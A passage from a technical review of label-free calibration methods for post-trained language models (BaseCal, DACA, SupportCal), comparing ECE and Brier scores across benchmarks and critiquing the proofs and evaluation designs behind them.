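| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.143 |

Base scoring lowered the average ECE across all fifteen combinations of model and dataset from 0.370 to 0.164, which Tan and colleagues report as a 55.65% reduction. It improved on the tuned model's own probabilities in every combination.

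The average combines very different results across datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.173 to 0.031, close to the 0.023 that temperature scaling achieved with labels. On Natural Questions it fell from 0.453 to 0.246, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.046. The base score on Natural Questions therefore still differed from actual accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

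The arithmetic mean may be part of the reason. Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.556 on Natural Questions when scored with its own probabilities. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that overconfident can be right at most 44% of the time. Averaging over predictable tokens makes it hard for confidence to fall that low, as in the last row of the token table. MMLU answers are a single letter, so this problem doesn't arise there, and the base score did well. But this explanation is untested. The base models might also be overconfident on these questions however the token probabilities are combined, and some SQuAD questions may make little sense without their passages. Repeating the test with the product instead of the mean would help separate these possibilities.

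In the MMLU row, the label-free method of Luo and colleagues reached an average ECE of 0.058, against 0.143 for a temperature fitted with labels on the same models. A temperature fitted with labels should be hard to beat without them, so the labelled baseline must have been a poor fit. One likely cause is that MMLU's large training split consists mostly of questions from other exams. The base score's advantage over labels on MMLU is probably due more to that training data than to the two methods.

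Tan and colleagues report the Brier score and ECE but not AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well the base score separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier scores allow a rough estimate, because the average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy is at least the square of the average gap. For Llama on Natural Questions, miscalibration therefore accounts for at least $0.246^2 \approx 0.061$ of the base score's Brier score of 0.235, which leaves at most about 0.174 for everything else. The same calculation leaves at most 0.183 for the tuned model's own probabilities and 0.172 for the labelled temperature. Because these are upper limits, they can't be used to rank the three methods. They do suggest that the base score's main fault on this dataset is that it is too high overall, and that it improves on the tuned model's own probabilities mainly by being less inflated.

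Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy. The tuned models' own probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.354, which is much worse. The base score averaged 0.223, only a little better than 0.25, and it was worse than 0.25 in five of the fifteen combinations.

### Comparison with other label-free scores

Tan and colleagues compared base scoring with three other methods that need no labels, all of which use only the tuned model. For *verbalised confidence*, they showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. For *P(True)*, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it assigned to the option "True". For *semantic entropy*, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the samples were spread over the groups, where a more even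 spread means lower confidence.

The table averages their results over all fifteen combinations and includes BaseCal-Proj, a cheaper version of the base score explained below.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own average probability | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| P(True) | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.357 | 0.341 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.287 | 0.312 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.186 | 0.235 |
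| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.164 | 0.223 |
| Temperature fitted with labels | 0.087 | 0.201 |

Verbalised confidence was the best of the three alternatives, and the 42.90% reduction in ECE in Tan and colleagues' abstract is relative to it. Its quality varied a lot between models. On Natural Questions, its ECE was 0.203 for OLMo 2, better than the base score's 0.230, but 0.472 for Qwen2.5. The OLMo 2 result was the only one of thirty comparisons (fifteen combinations and two measures) where neither version of BaseCal was the best label-free method.

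The comparison is less fair to semantic entropy than it looks in the table. Semantic entropy was designed to detect likely errors by ranking answers. It isn't a probability, so Tan and colleagues had to rescale it to between 0 and 1 before they could compute an ECE, and a different rescaling would have changed the ECE without changing the ranking. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the ten answers more alike and so increases the apparent confidence.

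The comparison omits a simpler sampling method, which uses the share of samples that agree with the answer as its confidence. This share is already a number from 0 to 1, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that a similar measure was well calibrated for base models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes such a method and finds that base scores perform poorly compared with it on Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

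Earlier comparisons of verbalised confidence with token probabilities reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews them and shows that the better method can change with the measuring procedure, even when the answer stays the same. The gap between 0.287 and 0.164 is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one prompt for verbalised confidence and three fairly small models.

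### Replacing the base model with a linear map

BaseCal-Proj avoids running the base model on every answer. At each position, most of a language model's computation goes into producing the final *hidden state*, a list of several thousand numbers. The output layer, a large matrix, then converts this hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. BaseCal-Proj takes the tuned model's final hidden state, estimates what the base model's would have been, and applies the base model's output layer to the estimate.

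The estimate is linear. If $h^{\text{tuned}}$ is the tuned model's final hidden state, with $d$ entries, the estimate is $W h^{\text{tuned}} + b$, where $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $b$ a list of $d$ numbers. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| W h^{\text{tuned}}_{t-1} + b - h^{\text{base}}_{t-1} \right\|^2,$$

where the state at position $t-1$ is the one that predicts token $t$. Both models process the same prompt and the same answer, and neither model's weights change. Tan and colleagues trained the map on the tuned model's answers to 10,000 questions per dataset (3,022 for WebQuestions, which is smaller) and used up to 2,000 more to decide when to stop. They needed the questions but not the correct answers.

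Once the map is trained, the confidence is again the average probability of the answer's tokens, now computed from the estimated states. The tuned model still generates its answers from its original states, so the answers don't change.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the map and the base model's output layer together need about a fifteenth of the memory and arithmetic of the full base model. The map has about 17 million parameters, because $d$ is 4,096. The output layer has about 525 million, because it has a row for each of 128,256 tokens. The user still has to run the full base model during training and needs its output layer permanently, so the method doesn't work with models available only through a company's interface.

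Using the map instead of the full base model gives somewhat worse calibration. The average ECE was 0.186 with the map, 0.164 with the full base model, and 0.370 with the tuned models' own probabilities. Most of the individual increases over the full base model were small. The largest was for Qwen2.5 7B on SQuAD, where the ECE was 0.409 with the map and 0.322 with the full base model.

Both versions continued to work on larger models. The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

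| Size | Tuned model's own average probability | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.085 | 0.054 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.050 | 0.044 |

Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement with size to better calibration in larger base models. The method also worked after each stage of OLMo 2's post-training, and the map's error did not grow as the model moved further from its base. The ECE was 0.058 after SFT, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 for the final model.

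Tan and colleagues trained the map on one of the four free-text datasets and tested it on the others. The average ECE differed by only 0.0005 from that of maps trained on the test dataset's own questions. When they transferred labelled temperature scaling in the same way, its ECE rose by 0.089 on average and by 0.216 in the worst case. A temperature that suits the model's accuracy on TriviaQA is too low for Natural Questions, where the model is wrong more often.

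Although the map was more stable on new data, for Llama its average error was higher than that of temperature scaling, even when temperature scaling used labels from the wrong dataset. Temperature scaling started from an average ECE of 0.063 on these four datasets, and the map from 0.202. Using labels from the wrong dataset added 0.089 to temperature scaling's error, bringing it to about 0.152. The map's advantage is that it needs no labels and perhaps avoids temperature scaling's worst failures.

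The four datasets are also quite similar, all consisting of short factual questions with the same style of prompt and answers a few words long. When Li and colleagues tried BaseCal-Proj on mathematical reasoning, which was outside the map's training data, it calibrated so poorly that they left it out of their main comparison.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the map helps a system decide which questions to answer. On TriviaQA, they kept only answers whose confidence was above a threshold and measured their accuracy. At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers selected using BaseCal-Proj were more accurate than those selected using the tuned model's own probabilities.

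This test doesn't show that the map is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because lower confidence makes any fixed threshold stricter. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first two are correct. A threshold of 0.75 keeps three answers, of which two are correct. If we subtract 0.1 from every confidence, the same threshold keeps only the two correct answers. Accuracy rises from 67% to 100%, although the order of the answers hasn't changed and a threshold of 0.85 would have kept the same two without any correction. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of the two methods when they keep the same number of answers, or report AUROC.

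The map still helps someone who wants answers that are right 90% of the time and has no labelled data for adjusting the threshold. If they set the threshold to 0.9, they will get closer to that target with the map than without it.

### Does calibration information survive tuning?

Because the linear map works, Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves at least some calibration information, and that a linear transformation of the tuned model's internal states can recover it. If they are right, the tuned model is overconfident mainly because of how it turns those states into probabilities.

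Their results support a weaker version of this claim more clearly than the full one. Temperature scaling is a special case of a linear map. If the two models have the same output layer, setting $W$ to the identity matrix divided by $T$ and $b$ to zero divides every hidden state, and therefore every logit, by $T$. A map with 17 million parameters can therefore lower the ECE just by reducing all confidences, without recovering anything about individual questions.

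On MMLU, BaseCal-Proj and the single temperature that Luo and colleagues fit to the base model had the same average ECE, 0.058, so BaseCal-Proj's extra parameters brought no improvement by this measure. Its average Brier score was lower, at 0.164 against 0.177, so it may have captured some information about particular questions that a single temperature can't express. There is no such comparison for free-text answers.

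To recover the base model's calibration, a map has to match the length of the base model's hidden states as well as their direction. Tan and colleagues also trained maps to match only the direction. These maps did well on MMLU, but their ECE on TriviaQA was between 0.50 and 0.61. The length of a hidden state acts like an inverse temperature, so a map with the right direction and the wrong length can produce probabilities that are far too high or too low.

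A low ECE is also poor evidence that the map reproduces the base model. When Tan and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network, the average ECE over three datasets fell slightly, from 0.138 to 0.123. But for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the network's ECE was 0.050, while the actual base model's was 0.112. A perfect copy would have matched the base model's ECE, so the network must have departed from the base model in a way that happened to lower it. The linear map could have done the same elsewhere. The researchers' plots show that the projected hidden states lie close to the base model's, but that would also be true of any map that corrected the average difference between the two models.

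Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which compared the internal states of base and tuned models. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and a direction found in one could be used to influence the other, so information about truth seems to survive post-training in linear form. But such a direction may not distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance. Du and colleagues also found that *entropy neurons*, which control how spread out a model's probabilities are, do not explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models, and its cause is still unclear.

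In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured how often the base version of Qwen2.5 7B answered each question correctly over 50 attempts, then trained a linear model to predict this share from the base model's hidden states. On new questions, the linear model explained up to 55% of the variance. So the base model has a fairly detailed linear signal of its own accuracy before any tuning.

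To test what remains after tuning, Miao and Ungar found the direction in each base model's states that corresponds to high stated confidence, and added it to the tuned model's states in varying amounts. The average stated confidence of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 11% to 96% depending on the amount, compared with 88% when they added nothing. They suggest that the tuned model still has the underlying signal but doesn't use it. But they also found that the directions for stated confidence and for accuracy are almost at right angles in the base model. Evidence that the stated-confidence direction survives tuning is therefore little evidence about the accuracy direction, which is the one that matters for calibration.

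There is also evidence that a tuned model's hidden states contain information that its token probabilities don't. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the average log probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8% of the variation in Gemma 3's stated confidence. The hidden states explained an additional 38% beyond what six summaries of the token probabilities explained together. This supports using hidden states instead of rescaling the final probabilities, but the experiment measured how well they predict stated confidence, which is often wrong.

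A direct test of the claim would compare the map's confidence in each answer with the real base model's confidence. It would also check whether the map's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than the tuned model's own probabilities do. As a control, the test would need a single temperature fitted to the base model's token probabilities on the same free-text answers.

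## How can the base model set the tuned model's temperature without labels?

Both versions of BaseCal use some part of the base model for as long as the system runs, whereas temperature scaling uses it only once, to fit the temperature. Fitting is also simple on multiple-choice questions, because both models assign probabilities to the same few option letters.

### Matching the base model's option probabilities

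The user collects $N$ questions, without answers, and runs both models on each. For question $n$, let $p_n$ be the base model's probabilities for the options and $z_n$ the tuned model's logits. The fitted temperature is the one that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, on average:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{KL}\bigl(p_n \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\bigr).$$

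This is ordinary temperature scaling with the base model's probabilities in place of the labels. If $p_n$ assigned probability 1 to the correct option, the KL divergence would be the tuned model's negative log probability for that option, which is the loss Guo and colleagues minimise.

Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit does. Write $q_n$ for the tuned model's probabilities at temperature $\tau$. At the best temperature,

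$$\sum_n \sum_i q_{n,i}\, z_{n,i} = \sum_n \sum_i p_{n,i}\, z_{n,i},$$

so the tuned model's logits have the same average whether we weight them by its own rescaled probabilities or by the base model's. Suppose there are two options and the tuned model always gives its choice 0.9, a logit gap of about 2.2. The condition then says that the new confidence equals the base model's average probability for the tuned model's choices. If the base model gives those choices 0.7, the new confidence is 0.7 and the temperature is $2.2/0.85 \approx 2.6$.

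### Why disagreements raise the temperature

Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability of only 0.4 and prefers the other option. No temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence in its choice below 0.5, because dividing the logits by a temperature never changes their order. The closest match is therefore as near to 0.5 as possible, so the temperature rises without limit.

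In a real set of questions, agreements and disagreements both affect the same temperature. For example, suppose the tuned model answers 100 two-option questions and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9. The base model agrees on 70 of them, with a probability of 0.8, and both models are right on 56 of those. On the other 30, the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability of 0.4, but the tuned model is right on 18. The tuned model's overall accuracy is therefore 74%.

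Fitting on all 100 questions gives a temperature of 2.9 and a confidence of $(70 \times 0.8 + 30 \times 0.4)/100 = 0.68$, which is 6 points too low. Luo and colleagues call this fit *naive confidence alignment*, and it typically makes the tuned model underconfident. They attribute this to tuning making the model more accurate, which the base model's confidence can't reflect. In the example, the base model's probabilities imply that the tuned model should get 12 of the 30 disputed questions right, but it gets 18. If it had got only 12, its accuracy would have been 68%, matching the naive fit's confidence.

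Luo and colleagues show the effect on Yi 1.5 9B, an open chat model, using MMLU exam questions on computer security and college chemistry. After naive alignment, the model was clearly underconfident. The temperature kept climbing throughout training when they fitted it on disagreement examples alone, but settled at a much lower value when they fitted it on agreement examples.

### Fitting on agreements only

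Their solution, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, is to leave the disagreements out. *Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment* (DACA) minimises

$$\sum_{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_n^{\text{base}} = \hat y_n^{\text{tuned}}\}\; \text{KL}\bigl(p_n \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\hat y_n$ is a model's highest-ranked option and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two models agree and 0 otherwise. The resulting temperature then applies to every answer, including answers to questions on which the models disagree.

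In the 100-question example, DACA gives a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.80. That is 6 points too high, because the tuned model is less accurate on the questions where the two models disagree than on the others. DACA implicitly assumes that the base model's confidence on the questions where they agree is about right for the rest too. Whether it beats the naive fit depends on how often the tuned model is right when the models disagree, which is impossible to measure without labels.

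Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using that subject's validation questions. They did this with five wordings of the prompt and averaged the results. The table shows the ECE for seven of their eleven models as percentages (23.68% is 0.2368 on the scale of the earlier tables).

| Tuned model | No correction | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
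| Gemma 3 12B | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.01% | 7.98% | 8.74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.86% | 9.26% | 8.63% |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 20.18% | 9.86% | 8.66% |

DACA did better than using labels to set the temperature on the first four models and worse on the other seven, with differences of at most 1.2 points. It beat CAPE on all eleven models. CAPE is a label-free method that averages the tuned model's predictions over different orderings of the options, and it reached only 13.91% for Gemma 3 12B.

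A method without labels can beat one with them on MMLU because MMLU has only about 27 validation questions per subject. Each label shows only whether one answer was right, which may be down to luck. The base model's probabilities vary less from question to question, so a fit to them is steadier when there are few questions. This advantage should shrink as the sample grows, and it did on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where Luo and colleagues used 30% of the questions for fitting. DACA brought Llama 3 70B from 19.81% to 3.46% and DeepSeek V2 Lite from 26.55% to 1.72%, and the temperature fitted with labels came within 0.2 points of DACA's result in both cases.

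The remaining errors on MMLU are probably smaller than they look, because many subjects have only about 100 test questions and sampling noise raises ECE on a small sample. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, 20 at each of the confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. By chance alone, its accuracy in a group will differ from its confidence by about 7.5 percentage points on average, so its expected ECE is about 7.5%. Much of the 8 to 10% in the last two columns may therefore be sampling noise, which would hide part of any difference between the methods.

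On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematical word problems, the comparison with labels was more mixed. For Qwen2.5 14B, DACA had a lower ECE than the temperature fitted with labels (2.80% against 5.22%), but a slightly worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213). Fitting with labels can give a higher ECE because temperature scaling minimises the log loss, and the temperature with the lowest log loss need not have the lowest ECE. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, fitting with labels gave a much lower ECE than DACA (3.02% against 7.49%).

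How developers tuned the model seems to make little difference to how well the method works. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B on MedMCQA. The ECE was 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3% after repeated rounds of DPO, and 17.0% after training on instructions that a model had generated for itself. DACA brought all three to about 7%. The base model's ECE was 9.5%, so a tuned model can end up better calibrated than the base model used to calibrate it. The researchers also used base models from other families to set GPT-4o's temperature.

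Luo and colleagues also tried fitting more flexible corrections than a single temperature in the same way. *Vector scaling* gives each option letter its own multiplier, and *matrix scaling* lets every option's logit affect every other's. For Qwen2.5 72B on MedMCQA, vector scaling gave an ECE of 4.13% and matrix scaling 4.41%, compared with 3.94% for a single temperature, so the extra parameters did not help.

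### Other groups' results with DACA

Tan and colleagues ran DACA on MMLU as a baseline for BaseCal. DACA lowered the ECE from 0.107 to 0.047 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.257 to 0.070 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.247 to 0.056 for OLMo 2 7B. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which proposes a rival label-free method, reports a drop from 0.286 to 0.034 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The two groups' ECEs for the tuned Llama model were very different before DACA, presumably because they prompted it differently, but similar afterward.

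DACA did less well on Qwen3 8B in the second comparison. It lowered the MMLU error from 0.175 to 0.081, while a temperature fitted with labels lowered it to 0.049 and the rival method to 0.048. The base model's own ECE was only 0.026, so a well-calibrated base model doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated result, as the 100-question example suggests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, another base model in the comparison was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.135, and the tuned model's error after DACA was 0.167.

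### Extending the fit to open-ended questions

A free-text answer has no fixed list of options for comparing the two models, so Luo and colleagues fit the temperature to P(True) instead. They give each model the tuned model's answer and ask whether it is correct, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. An agreement example is one where both models favour the same option. This method doesn't use the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Tan and colleagues describe DACA as restricted to multiple-choice formats.

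Luo and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, using the base versions of Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B as references for all the tuned models in each family. The table shows the two tuned models whose reference was their own base model.

| Tuned model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.96% | 5.24% | 0.359 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.50% | 17.00% | 0.430 | 0.278 |

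Despite the large drop in ECE, both models still have slightly worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. So do the other four models in the experiment. Qwen2.5 32B's average log loss was 0.698 after fitting, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for answering 0.5 every time. The temperature seems to have improved calibration mainly by moving every confidence towards 0.5. It can't have improved the ranking of the answers, because there are only two options, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of these answers to trust.

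### When is the best temperature infinite?

Luo and colleagues support leaving out the disagreements with their Proposition 3.3, which concerns a single question with $k$ options. By this proposition, if the tuned model prefers option $c$ and the base model gives $c$ a probability below $1/k$, then the temperature that minimises the KL divergence is infinite.

With two options this is true, for the reason given above. With three or more it can fail. Take a question with three options, where the tuned model's logits are 10, 9 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The tuned model prefers the first option, and the base model gives that option less than 1/3. According to the proposition, the best temperature is infinite, which would make the three probabilities equal. But the best temperature is in fact about 3.7:

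| Temperature | Tuned model's probabilities | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 3.7 | 0.55, 0.42, 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 |

The models assign different probabilities to the first two options, but both give the third almost no probability. Raising the temperature helps by bringing the first two probabilities closer together, but it also makes the third option more probable, and above 3.7 this harm outweighs the benefit.

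The gap is in the proof in the paper's appendix, which correctly shows that the cross-entropy (the part of the KL divergence that depends on the temperature) goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero and to $\log k$ as the temperature grows. The proof then assumes that the cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the temperature rises, and concludes that its lowest value lies at infinite temperature. The proposition's conditions do not imply this steady decrease. In the example, the cross-entropy falls from 1.10 at a temperature of 1 to 0.82 at 3.7, then rises back towards 1.10. The proof also includes the claim that the uniform distribution is "typically" a better approximation than one concentrated on $c$, but even where that holds, some temperature in between may give a better approximation than either.

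Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, give the exact condition. (Linhan Luo, the first author, is not the Beier Luo who led the work on DACA.) For each question they define a margin, which is the average of the tuned model's logits weighted by the base model's probabilities, minus their plain average:

$$m_n = \sum_i p_{n,i}\, z_{n,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_i z_{n,i}.$$

Each question $n$ has a weight $w_n$ in the fit. A finite best temperature exists if and only if the weighted average of the margins is positive and the tuned model's logits differ on at least one question.

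The proof uses $\beta = 1/\tau$, so an infinite temperature corresponds to $\beta = 0$. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so its slope increases with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the tuned model's probabilities are all equal, and the slope is minus the average margin. For large $\beta$ the slope is positive, because the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on its top option and the base model doesn't. If the average margin is positive, the slope starts negative and reaches zero exactly once, at the best temperature. If the average margin is zero or negative, the slope is never negative, and the loss is lowest at $\beta = 0$.

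In the example, the weighted average is $0.30 \times 10 + 0.69 \times 9 = 9.21$ and the plain average is 6.33, so the margin is 2.88 and the best temperature is finite.

The condition also shows that agreement on the top option doesn't guarantee a finite temperature. If the logits are still 10, 9 and 0 but the base model's probabilities are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.38, both models now prefer the first option, so DACA would include the question. But the weighted average is only 5.98, so the margin is negative and this question alone would drive the temperature to infinity. This happens because the base model gives a probability of 0.38 to the third option, while the tuned model gives it almost none.

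None of this refutes DACA. A disagreement can cause trouble even if its own best temperature is finite, as long as that temperature is higher than the other questions'. Luo and colleagues' experiments show that disagreements usually push the temperature up, regardless of the theorem's exact form. But the harmful questions are not exactly the ones on which the models disagree.

When the best temperature is infinite, the reported one depends on when the optimiser stops. DACA uses the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.05 and 400 passes over the data. Adam changes a parameter by roughly the step size at each update, and a small MMLU subject needs only one update per pass. If the temperature itself is the parameter, it can therefore rise by only about 20. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which uses DACA as a baseline, stops after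 300 passes, so a temperature fitted to disagreements alone could differ between the two setups. Checking the sign of the average margin first takes one line of arithmetic and no labels.

### Readmitting some of the disagreements

DACA's filter discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues found that tuned models disagreed with their own base models on a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. For a typical model, nearly half of the MathQA questions therefore have no effect on the temperature.

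As disagreements were gradually added back at full weight, average ECE on both datasets first fell, then rose as the fraction included approached 100%. It was lowest with roughly 40 to 60% of them included, so leaving them all out was not the best choice on average.

The same thing happens in the 100-question example. Fitting on the 70 agreements gave a confidence of 0.80, and fitting on all 100 questions gave 0.68, while the accuracy was 0.74. Adding 12 of the 30 disagreements to the agreements gives a confidence of 0.74, which matches the accuracy. Any 12 would give this result, because the disagreements are all alike. So the experiment doesn't show that some disagreements are more informative than others. If DACA's temperature is somewhat too low and the naive one is too high, any method that gives a temperature between them will look good.

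Luo, Lin and colleagues took the result as a reason to weight each disagreement separately. Their method, SupportCal, has two ingredients. The first, *relative support*, is the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice, divided by its probability for its own favourite:

$$u_n = \frac{p_{n,\hat y_n}}{\max_i p_{n,i}},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the tuned model's choice. It is 1 when the models agree, close to 1 when the base model sees a near tie, and close to 0 when the base model strongly prefers something else. In the three-option example it is $0.30/0.69 \approx 0.43$.

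The second ingredient is *corroboration*. High relative support may mean that the base model considers the tuned model's choice a serious contender, or only that it has no idea and spreads its probability over everything. Luo, Lin and colleagues therefore bring in $M$ other base models of similar size, compute each one's relative support for the tuned model's choice, and take the average, $c_n$. The weight of a question is

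$$w_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tuned model and its own base agree,} \\ u_n\, c_n & \text{if they disagree.} \end{cases}$$

If two other base models have relative support of 0.9 and 1 in the three-option example, $c_n$ is 0.95 and the weight is about 0.41. The temperature then minimises the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_n w_n\, \text{KL}\bigl(p_n \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\bigr)}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

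The target probabilities $p_n$ come only from the tuned model's own base model. The other base models affect how much each question counts, and they are no longer needed once the temperature is set.

SupportCal's method for choosing these other models is open to question. For a given $M$, it tries every combination from the pool and keeps the one with the highest average support for the tuned model's choices on the disputed questions. Because this score is a plain average over the models, the result is the same as ranking them individually and taking the top $M$. Choosing models because they support the tuned model's choices makes their support less informative. A base model that spreads its probability almost evenly would also score very well, since 0.25 divided by 0.26 is 0.96. Corroboration was meant to correct this same weakness in the tuned model's own base.

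### How much SupportCal improves on DACA

Luo, Lin and colleagues compared the methods on twelve tuned models for MedMCQA and seven for MathQA. They fitted each temperature on 30% of the questions, measured ECE on the other 70%, and averaged over five random splits. The table shows results with two extra base models for MedMCQA and one for MathQA, and using more made almost no difference.

| Method | MedMCQA, average ECE | MathQA, average ECE |
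|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.93% | 26.35% |
| CAPE | 17.96% | 7.53% |
| DACA | 6.65% | 7.79% |
| SupportCal | 5.07% | 5.70% |

SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA on all nineteen pairings of model and dataset, which is good evidence that DACA's temperature tends to be too low on these questions. The improvement is usually small compared with the 20 or 30 points that either method removes, and a few models account for much of the average. On MathQA, Yi 1.5 9B's ECE was 19.81% with DACA and 11.26% with SupportCal. That is more than half of the total gain across the seven models, and the median gain was 0.67 points. On MedMCQA, Gemma 3 4B's ECE fell from 9.24% to 2.88%, while the median gain was about 1 point.

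Matching the base model is evidently not always the best one can do without labels. CAPE, which doesn't use a base model, has a slightly lower average than DACA on MathQA. It also beat SupportCal on three of the seven models there, two of them by a wide margin: 1.83% against 6.13% for Llama 3 8B, and 2.12% against 7.40% for Qwen2.5 32B. But it was much worse than SupportCal on most of the others, and it has to run the tuned model several times on every question.

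Besides question answering, Luo, Lin and colleagues tested the methods on classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative. SupportCal had a lower error than DACA for all six models, but the average fell only from 16.59% to 15.06%. Such a large remaining error suggests a problem other than the treatment of disagreements, perhaps the base models' own calibration on this task.

To test whether corroboration matters, the researchers removed it and weighted the disagreements by relative support from the tuned model's own base model alone. They report results for five cases, which they chose because this version did worse on them than the full method.

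| Model and dataset | DACA | Own base's support only | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 Lite, MedMCQA | 1.56% | 3.05% | 1.56% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, MedMCQA | 2.74% | 3.76% | 2.28% |
| Llama 3 8B, MathQA | 6.57% | 6.94% | 6.13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MathQA | 6.10% | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MathQA | 7.49% | 9.24% | 7.40% |

In all five cases, weighting disagreements by the base model's support for its tuned version's answer was worse than discarding them. So that support isn't a reliable guide to how much a disputed question should count. The cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

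They also leave open why corroboration helps. Multiplying by $c_n$, which is at most 1, never raises the weight of a disagreement and usually lowers it. In three of the five cases, the full method ends up within 0.1 points of DACA, as it would if the lower weights had just prevented most of the harm from the disagreements. Across all the models, disagreements with a positive margin had an average weight of 0.37 on MedMCQA and 0.32 on MathQA, while those with a negative margin averaged 0.24 on MedMCQA and 0.19 on MathQA. A useful control would give every disagreement the same weight of about 0.3, without using other base models. If that did as well as SupportCal, the gain would come from a better compromise between DACA and the naive fit, and the other base models would be unnecessary.

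### What one temperature cannot correct

Even an ideal temperature is a single number for a whole set of questions. In the 100-question example, the best temperature gives every answer a confidence of 0.74, which matches the average accuracy of 74%. But the tuned model is right on 80% of the questions where its base agrees and 60% of those where it doesn't, so the confidence is 6 points too low for the first group and 14 points too high for the second. Both groups get the same temperature, even though fitting it required knowing which group each question was in.

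The MMLU results of Tan and colleagues suggest that this loss matters in practice. Scoring each answer with the base model gave an average Brier score of 0.155 over their three models, while DACA gave 0.177. The corresponding ECEs were 0.041 and 0.058, a difference probably too small to explain most of the gap in Brier scores. More likely, scoring each answer separately with the base model helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

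Luo and colleagues report that DACA helps a system decide which MedMCQA questions to answer, since the answers above each confidence threshold were more accurate after the correction. But this test has the same flaw as the one Tan and colleagues ran for BaseCal, because lowering every confidence makes a fixed threshold stricter.

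## What can the difference between the two models' logits tell us?

A temperature shrinks every question's logits by the same factor. Mixing in the base model's logits changes each question differently, depending on how far the two models differ there. The mixture is

$$z^{\text{mix}} = z^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\bigl(z^{\text{tuned}} - z^{\text{base}}\bigr).$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between give the normalised geometric average from the first section, except that $\alpha$ now weights the tuned model instead of the base model.

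### Mixing as a change of reward

If reward training reached its ideal optimum, the tuned probability of an answer would be proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away. Substituting this into the mixture gives

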